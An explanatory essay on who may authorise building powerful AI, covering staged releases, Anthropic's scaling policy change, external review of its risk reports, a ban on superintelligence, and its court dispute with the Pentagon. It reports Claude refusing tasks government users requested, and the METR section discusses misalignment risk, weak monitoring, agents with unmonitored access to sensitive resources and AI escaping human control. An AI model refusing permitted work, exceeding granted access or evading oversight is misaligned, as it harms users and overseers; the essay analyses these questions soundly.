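In "GPT-2: 1.5B Release" (2019), OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, but its partners had found reasons for concern. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the model's text was, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly more than the 6.72 for the version already public. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which the company considered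 too low for anyone to rely on the detector alone.

Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention and of keeping researchers from checking its results. The delay had limited effect because in August two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 of computing.

The absence of misuse has at least two explanations. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. The first seems more likely, since little changed when the full model came out. People have used later language models for nearly every misuse on OpenAI's list, so the company was probably right about the kind of harm but wrong about which model would cause it. OpenAI also could not recall a version once it was released, only postpone the next one.

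### Claude Mythos Preview

Seven years later, Anthropic gave a more specific reason for holding back a model. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected organisations under Project Glasswing. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, the company argued that the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws unknown to the software's maker, and that if everyone got it at once, attackers could use those flaws before defenders had fixed them. The preview went to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026), and the programme included up to $100 million in credits for using it.

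On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. The company kept Claude Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards, for selected users.

Two days later Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published its assessment of the public evidence. It separated two abilities that Anthropic had announced together:

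- **Exploiting a known flaw.** Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into an index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.
- **Finding flaws.** At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for much more searching, so the rise does not show that the model was better at it. In the code of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

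The security expert Bruce Schneier called Anthropic's announcement a marketing stunt. Others pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on many tests, and that its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI answered that some of these comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests where both models were close to the maximum score. It concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype. The evidence therefore supports some restriction, more clearly because the model could have helped attackers exploit known flaws than because it had a new ability to find them.

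Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, criticised the method, arguing that keeping a strong model for private use was itself risky. He said Anthropic should release a version that refused too many hacking requests, because a developer learns much more from general use. This uses van de Poel's case for learning from experience to argue against a restricted release. Two months later, Anthropic did roughly what Barak suggested. Restriction also favours whoever is on the list, and Barlow (2026) reports in *‘Releasing a model this capable comes with risks’* that some early users called the public launch a "preview of AI inequality".

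| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Main fear | Fake news, impersonation and spam | Attacks on software before anyone fixed it |
| Time until wide release | Nearly nine months | Nine weeks, for a model of the same class |
| Purpose of the delay | Watching for misuse and studying detection | Letting defenders find and fix flaws first |
| Form of wide release | Weights that anyone could download | Access through the company, with safeguards |
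| Could the developer withdraw it? | No | Yes |

Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that a US export order in June shut down other versions of Mythos, and that early testers such as Cisco kept the preview while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost it. Nobody could have enforced a similar order against GPT-2 after November 2019.

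Anthropic's delay had a clearer purpose than OpenAI's, but it is uncertain whether nine weeks was enough. The number of recorded flaws was still rising in May, and that number does not show how many had been fixed. Both companies decided for themselves when to go ahead.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once set itself stricter conditions. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outstripped its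 ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Because the promise covered training, it was one of the few published conditions on building a system as well as on releasing it.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic now promises to publish safety roadmaps, issue a risk report every three to six months, and match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). Time magazine reported that the company would still "delay" development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

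The change replaces a condition about the model with one that is partly about the competition. If two companies with the new rule were roughly level, neither would be leading, so neither would have to delay, however dangerous their models were, whereas the old rule would have stopped both.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was pressure from rivals. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the company argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It had hoped the industry would come to agree about the risks, but that had not happened. It also mentioned the lack of effective regulation in a statement reported by Firstpost. In October, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

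Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. The objection is a good one, because competition was predictable. The promise was valuable because it was meant to hold even when stopping was hard, but Anthropic withdrew it once that happened.

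But a strict rule can corrupt the tests it depends on, because a company that would lose everything by pausing has a strong motive to decide that its safeguards are adequate. The new reports have also disclosed more than sceptics expected. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists some of the August report's disclosures, including a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Companies also sometimes slow down without a rule. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that after the incidents of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety.

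Such decisions are welcome, but nobody can rely on them. Anthropic also revises the policy often. It had issued three more versions by the end of May, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on company policies like this one, and a company cannot amend those laws by itself.

### Can outsiders check the conditions?

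With the pause gone, permission depends mostly on the risk reports, so it matters whether anyone can check them. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, or pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. That reason will no longer hold as the models improve. The reviewers gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

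The reviewers also were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The effect of this can be worked out with invented figures. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk is really high. If the methods give a reassuring result 90 per cent of the time when the risk is low and 70 per cent of the time when it is high, then after a reassuring result the chance that the risk is high is

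(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 8 per cent.

The report would have lowered the chance only from 10 per cent to 8. A rule that let Anthropic continue after every reassuring report would hardly restrain it.

The reviewers also had limited access, relying only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their work as "relatively lightweight". Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

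METR had much better access when it studied how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate worry, but the removal means readers have to trust METR's judgement.

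*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers with a flat no, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Some of METR's staff also have close social ties to people at AI companies, as METR acknowledges. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but they don't fit well with the October review, which showed little sign of favouritism.

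More independence would not solve the technical problem of measuring risk. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. The condition is meant to ensure that the risk is low, but for now outsiders can check only whether Anthropic published a report on time and let reviewers see it.

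### A ban with two conditions

A ban can also have conditions. The Statement on Superintelligence, the October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, sets two conditions for lifting the ban, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Scientists must broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and there must be "strong public buy-in". Both conditions are necessary under this wording, but meeting them would not guarantee that the ban ends.

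Unlike Anthropic's old promise, the ban would bind every developer and apply from the start, but its threshold is much vaguer. If superintelligence has to outperform people at essentially every mental task, a system that beat everyone at everything except writing poetry might not qualify but could be just as dangerous. Developers might also learn only after training that a system had passed the threshold, so a workable law would need one that inspectors can measure beforehand, such as computing power.

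The first condition requires agreement that superintelligence *will* be built safely, not just that it could be. Scientists might accept that a method works and still doubt that a company in a hurry would use it. They would need evidence about the developers and their inspectors as well as the technology.

That evidence would have to come from weaker systems, since the ban forbids building the real one. Anthropic's risk report warns that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would make such evidence unreliable. Scientists might come to trust the evidence if they repeatedly and correctly predicted how larger models would behave, and if independent teams could reliably find faults that others had deliberately hidden in a model. Nobody has settled what share of scientists would count as a broad consensus, or whether those employed by AI companies should be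 included.

The best justification for the second condition is that how much risk to accept is not a scientific question. Two scientists might agree on all the facts and both put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent, yet one might call that safe and the other reckless.

Public buy-in is easier to measure but no better defined. It could mean a majority in opinion polls, a referendum or a vote in parliament, and the public could be that of one country or of every country that would bear the risk. Van de Poel's requirement of approval by democratically legitimised bodies is more practical, because everyone can see whether a legislature has voted.

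Critics can fairly say that conditions this demanding might never be met, which would make the ban effectively permanent. The biologists who paused work on recombinant DNA agreed on terms for resuming within a year, but they could test their weakened bacteria in a sealed laboratory. Supporters of the Statement can reply that if scientists never agree that superintelligence would be safe, that is a reason to keep the ban. This reply will persuade only people who think the benefits can wait, or that safer AI tools can provide most of them.

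## Who may decide

A requirement of public buy-in concerns who has the right to decide, not what the right decision is. If a court acquits a guilty man, the verdict is wrong, but the court had the right to give it, and his neighbours may not lock him up themselves. A decision is legitimate if whoever makes it has the right to do so and stays within the limits of that right. Other people then have a reason to accept it even if they think it is mistaken. A legitimate decision to build something can therefore be a bad one, and a company can make a good choice about something it had no right to decide.

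### Five possible deciders

Suppose a police force asks a company for a program that tracks people across a city's cameras. The company's executives, its engineers, the police, the elected council and the residents could each claim the right to decide whether it should be built.

The executives probably know better than anyone how often the program mistakes one person for another, and nobody should force them to make something they think is wrong. But the residents didn't choose them and can't remove them, and the company earns money only if it goes ahead. The executives therefore have a much stronger right to refuse than to build, since building exposes the residents to a risk, while refusing may deny them a benefit.

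The engineers also have a right to refuse work on grounds of conscience, and they may notice a fault before their managers admit it. But that right covers only their own labour and doesn't entitle them to decide for the city. The best argument against letting them decide is that they represent nobody. If ten engineers with rare skills could block a program that nearly every resident wanted, the decision would still be made by an unelected group, only a different one.

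The police, as customers, know what they need and have to answer for the results. But their wish to buy the program is not enough permission to build it, because the people it follows bear most of the consequences. In most markets, the customer bears them.

The council has the best general claim to decide. Residents can vote it out, and its rules bind every company, so if it refuses a capability, a competitor can't just take over the work. However, a majority can vote to surveil a minority, and a government is often a customer for the technology it regulates. With a frontier model, the voters of one country may also be deciding for everyone else.

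The residents' own claim rests on the idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, including children and foreigners, who can't vote. The philosopher Robert Goodin (2007) pointed out that who is affected depends on what gets decided. To be safe, one would have to consult everybody who might be affected. For a frontier model that could be everyone alive, and if each of them had a veto, nobody could build anything.

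These claims conflict less if refusing and authorising are separate rights. Anyone may decline to take part, but only a body that answers to the people at risk may authorise a dangerous project. This doesn't settle what happens when the government is itself the customer and treats a supplier's refusal as a threat.

### Anthropic's two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic, whose terms already allowed offensive cyber operations, dropped most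 of its restrictions. It refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could identify and attack a target by itself.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company three days to agree or be designated a supply chain risk. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing business with the company. On 3 March he made the designation formal under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

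The government's case is mainly about democratic authority. Voters choose the president, and Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance. A supplier that adds its own limits takes part of the decision away from people whom voters can remove. Hegseth called this "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Another argument is practical. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, officers would have to check during an operation which tools they could rely on. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) he objects to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

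Anthropic gave a different reason for each refusal. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which is a judgement about its own product that could change as models improve. It said AI had changed what is possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, American agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. When analysts had to read the records, the work involved limited how many people an agency could follow. AI removes most of that limit without any change in the law, so a promise to do only what is lawful restrains an agency much less than it used to.

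That is a good argument for changing the law, but a weaker one for letting a company write the missing rule. Congress has a much better claim to write it. In June Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Until such a rule becomes law, the department or the supplier has to use its own judgement.

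The word "veto" overstates what Anthropic asked for. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Hegseth said there were many. Anthropic was limiting what it would sell, and the military could still buy the same thing elsewhere. The government's worry would be more serious if every good supplier set the same limits, or if one model were so much better than the others that the military needed it.

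### Two courts and two laws

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the designation under the first law was unlawful. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given it no hearing beforehand, and had applied the law to a company that did not meet its definition of a risk. The department's four-page memorandum justifying the designation relied on the claim that Anthropic had access to Claude after installation. The department later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

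Lin also thought the department had not behaved as if it feared sabotage. It had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security, kept negotiating after the designation, and was still discussing work with Anthropic's Mythos model. She blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors as well, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But she accepted that the department may choose its AI supplier.

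The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law covers the risk that somebody will sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to disrupt its use or deny it to the government. On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned roughly as follows:

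1. To "manipulate" a product means to arrange or control it skilfully, whatever the motive.
2. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these have stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested.
3. Anthropic can't reach a version already installed, but the department will need new versions, and Anthropic shapes each of them.
4. So the department could reasonably conclude that Claude might fail to perform when needed.
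5. It did not have to examine every possible use by every contractor before excluding Claude.

*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also said balancing the risks is a matter for the president and the secretary. The majority rejected the retaliation claim as well. Anthropic had argued publicly for limits on AI throughout 2024 and 2025, and the department had responded by giving it more work. The department acted only after the company refused the contract term, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

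Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress meant subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, and in her view the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar criticism, although CCIA is a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court.

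The majority is right that software that refuses a commander's order causes the same problem whether its maker intended sabotage or acted on moral grounds. But the evidence that Claude would refuse is thin. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that the government cited involved the ordinary commercial version, and Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its contract with the military. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but this argument from unpredictability applies equally to the models that the Pentagon buys from Anthropic's rivals.

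The two rulings are compatible as readings of the two laws, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. They differ on motive. Lin found punishment for criticism, while the majority found a disagreement over a contract. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

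Neither court doubted that Anthropic could decline to sell or that the department could stop buying. They disagreed about what else the government may do to a supplier that refuses. An elected government acts legitimately only within the powers the law gives it. If Henderson is right, the department used a law aimed at saboteurs to win a dispute with a supplier, and Hegseth's democratic authority does not make that legitimate. If the majority is right, Congress gave him the power, and critics should ask Congress to take it back.

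### Resignations from Google DeepMind

Anthropic's refusal kept AI out of the disputed work only briefly. In April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful purpose, and some Google employees then had to decide whether to stay at the company.

In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner recounts trying to stop the deal from inside the company. He lobbied Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who signed a court brief in support of Anthropic. Turner also used his own time to write red lines and oversight rules for government contracts, and experts in military and surveillance law reviewed them. By his account, senior managers insisted that Google would not give in, nobody evaluated his proposal, and the company then quietly signed the deal.

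Turner reports that Demis Hassabis insisted Google's AI principles "haven't changed". Hassabis had helped announce the removal of the 2018 promise not to build weapons, though his claim may be true of the version published in 2025. Google replied publicly that it still supported the consensus on human oversight.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently, resigned in October, objecting to Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes the letter in which she urged colleagues to "stay human". She objected to more than military use, writing that AI might do good in another world, but that racing to deploy AI agents in this one would "definitely be a net evil".

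Resigning satisfies a duty not to take part in something wrong. The prospect of taking part also troubled George, the chemist offered a job in a weapons laboratory. Resigning does much less to satisfy a duty to prevent the wrong, because Google can hire a replacement and the people who leave are those most likely to object to the next contract. Liguori's departure took nobody away from weapons work, so it could affect that work only through what she said in public.

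Staff have the most influence when many of them might leave and few people could replace them. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave. His argument fits what happened in 2018, when thousands of Google employees signed a letter and the company gave up Project Maven. In 2026, more than 580 signed a letter, but Google went ahead despite their objections. An employee who believes there is a duty to prevent the harm should therefore probably first object together with others, and resign if that fails, as Turner did. Someone whose own work contributes directly to the harm has less reason to wait before resigning.

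### What polls can authorise

In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 per cent of US adults said AI is developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That figure combines people who are mildly uneasy with people who are frightened, so it can't show how many would give anything up to reduce the risk.

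Pollsters have asked more directly whether superintelligence should be built. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation. In a YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults in January 2025, for the campaign group ControlAI, 60 per cent favoured outlawing AI that is smarter than humans. Both organisations want such limits, so the wording deserves a close look. The American figure includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept superhuman AI once it is proven safe and controllable.

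With a random sample of 2,000 people, the usual margin of error for a result of 64 per cent is

1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 2,000) ≈ 2.1 percentage points.

A poll's margin of error covers only chance in who was sampled, not the effect of the wording or of asking people about something they have hardly thought about. It also matters whether the question is about AI in general or a particular use. In the *Particip-AI* study, 83 per cent of participants said that developers should go ahead with the particular use they had just considered. A person can consistently want AI in general to slow down and still want a program that finds tumours, so a poll about AI in general is of little help in deciding whether to build any one system.

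A poll cannot authorise anything by itself. The respondents have not heard the other side and don't have to answer for the result, and nobody agreed beforehand to be bound by it. But a poll can refute a claim of consent. If a company says that the public wants superintelligence as soon as possible, a poll in which only 5 per cent agree is good evidence against it. Polls can also show that the "strong public buy-in" required by the Statement on Superintelligence is missing, but a favourable poll would not be enough to establish that it exists.

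### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly or jury deals with some of these weaknesses. Organisers choose a small group at random, adjusting the selection so that it resembles the population. The members hear and question experts who disagree with one another, then discuss the matter for days before making recommendations.

Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) reported on two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members, that considered whether an AI system should be accurate or able to explain itself when it can't be both. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, most jurors preferred accuracy. For recruitment and criminal justice, they thought explanations were at least as important. An opinion poll that asked only whether AI should be explainable would have missed this difference. In 2020, the Ada Lovelace Institute organised the Citizens' Biometrics Council, in which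 50 members of the British public discussed technologies such as face recognition. They asked for new legislation, an independent oversight body and minimum standards.

In 2023 Anthropic ran a larger and quicker exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. The participants did not deliberate together, and Anthropic had already decided to build a chatbot.

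All three exercises were mainly about how people should build or use AI. The organisers chose the question, which gave them considerable power over the answer. An assembly could just as well consider whether anyone should build a system for tracking people across a city, with "no" as an option. Its members would still represent the public only in a statistical sense, because the public would not have elected them and could not remove them.

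When Ireland reconsidered its ban on abortion, an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended a change in 2017, parliament examined the proposal, and voters approved it in a referendum the following year. A government could use the same process to decide whether a particular AI capability should be built, although the result would bind developers only in that country.
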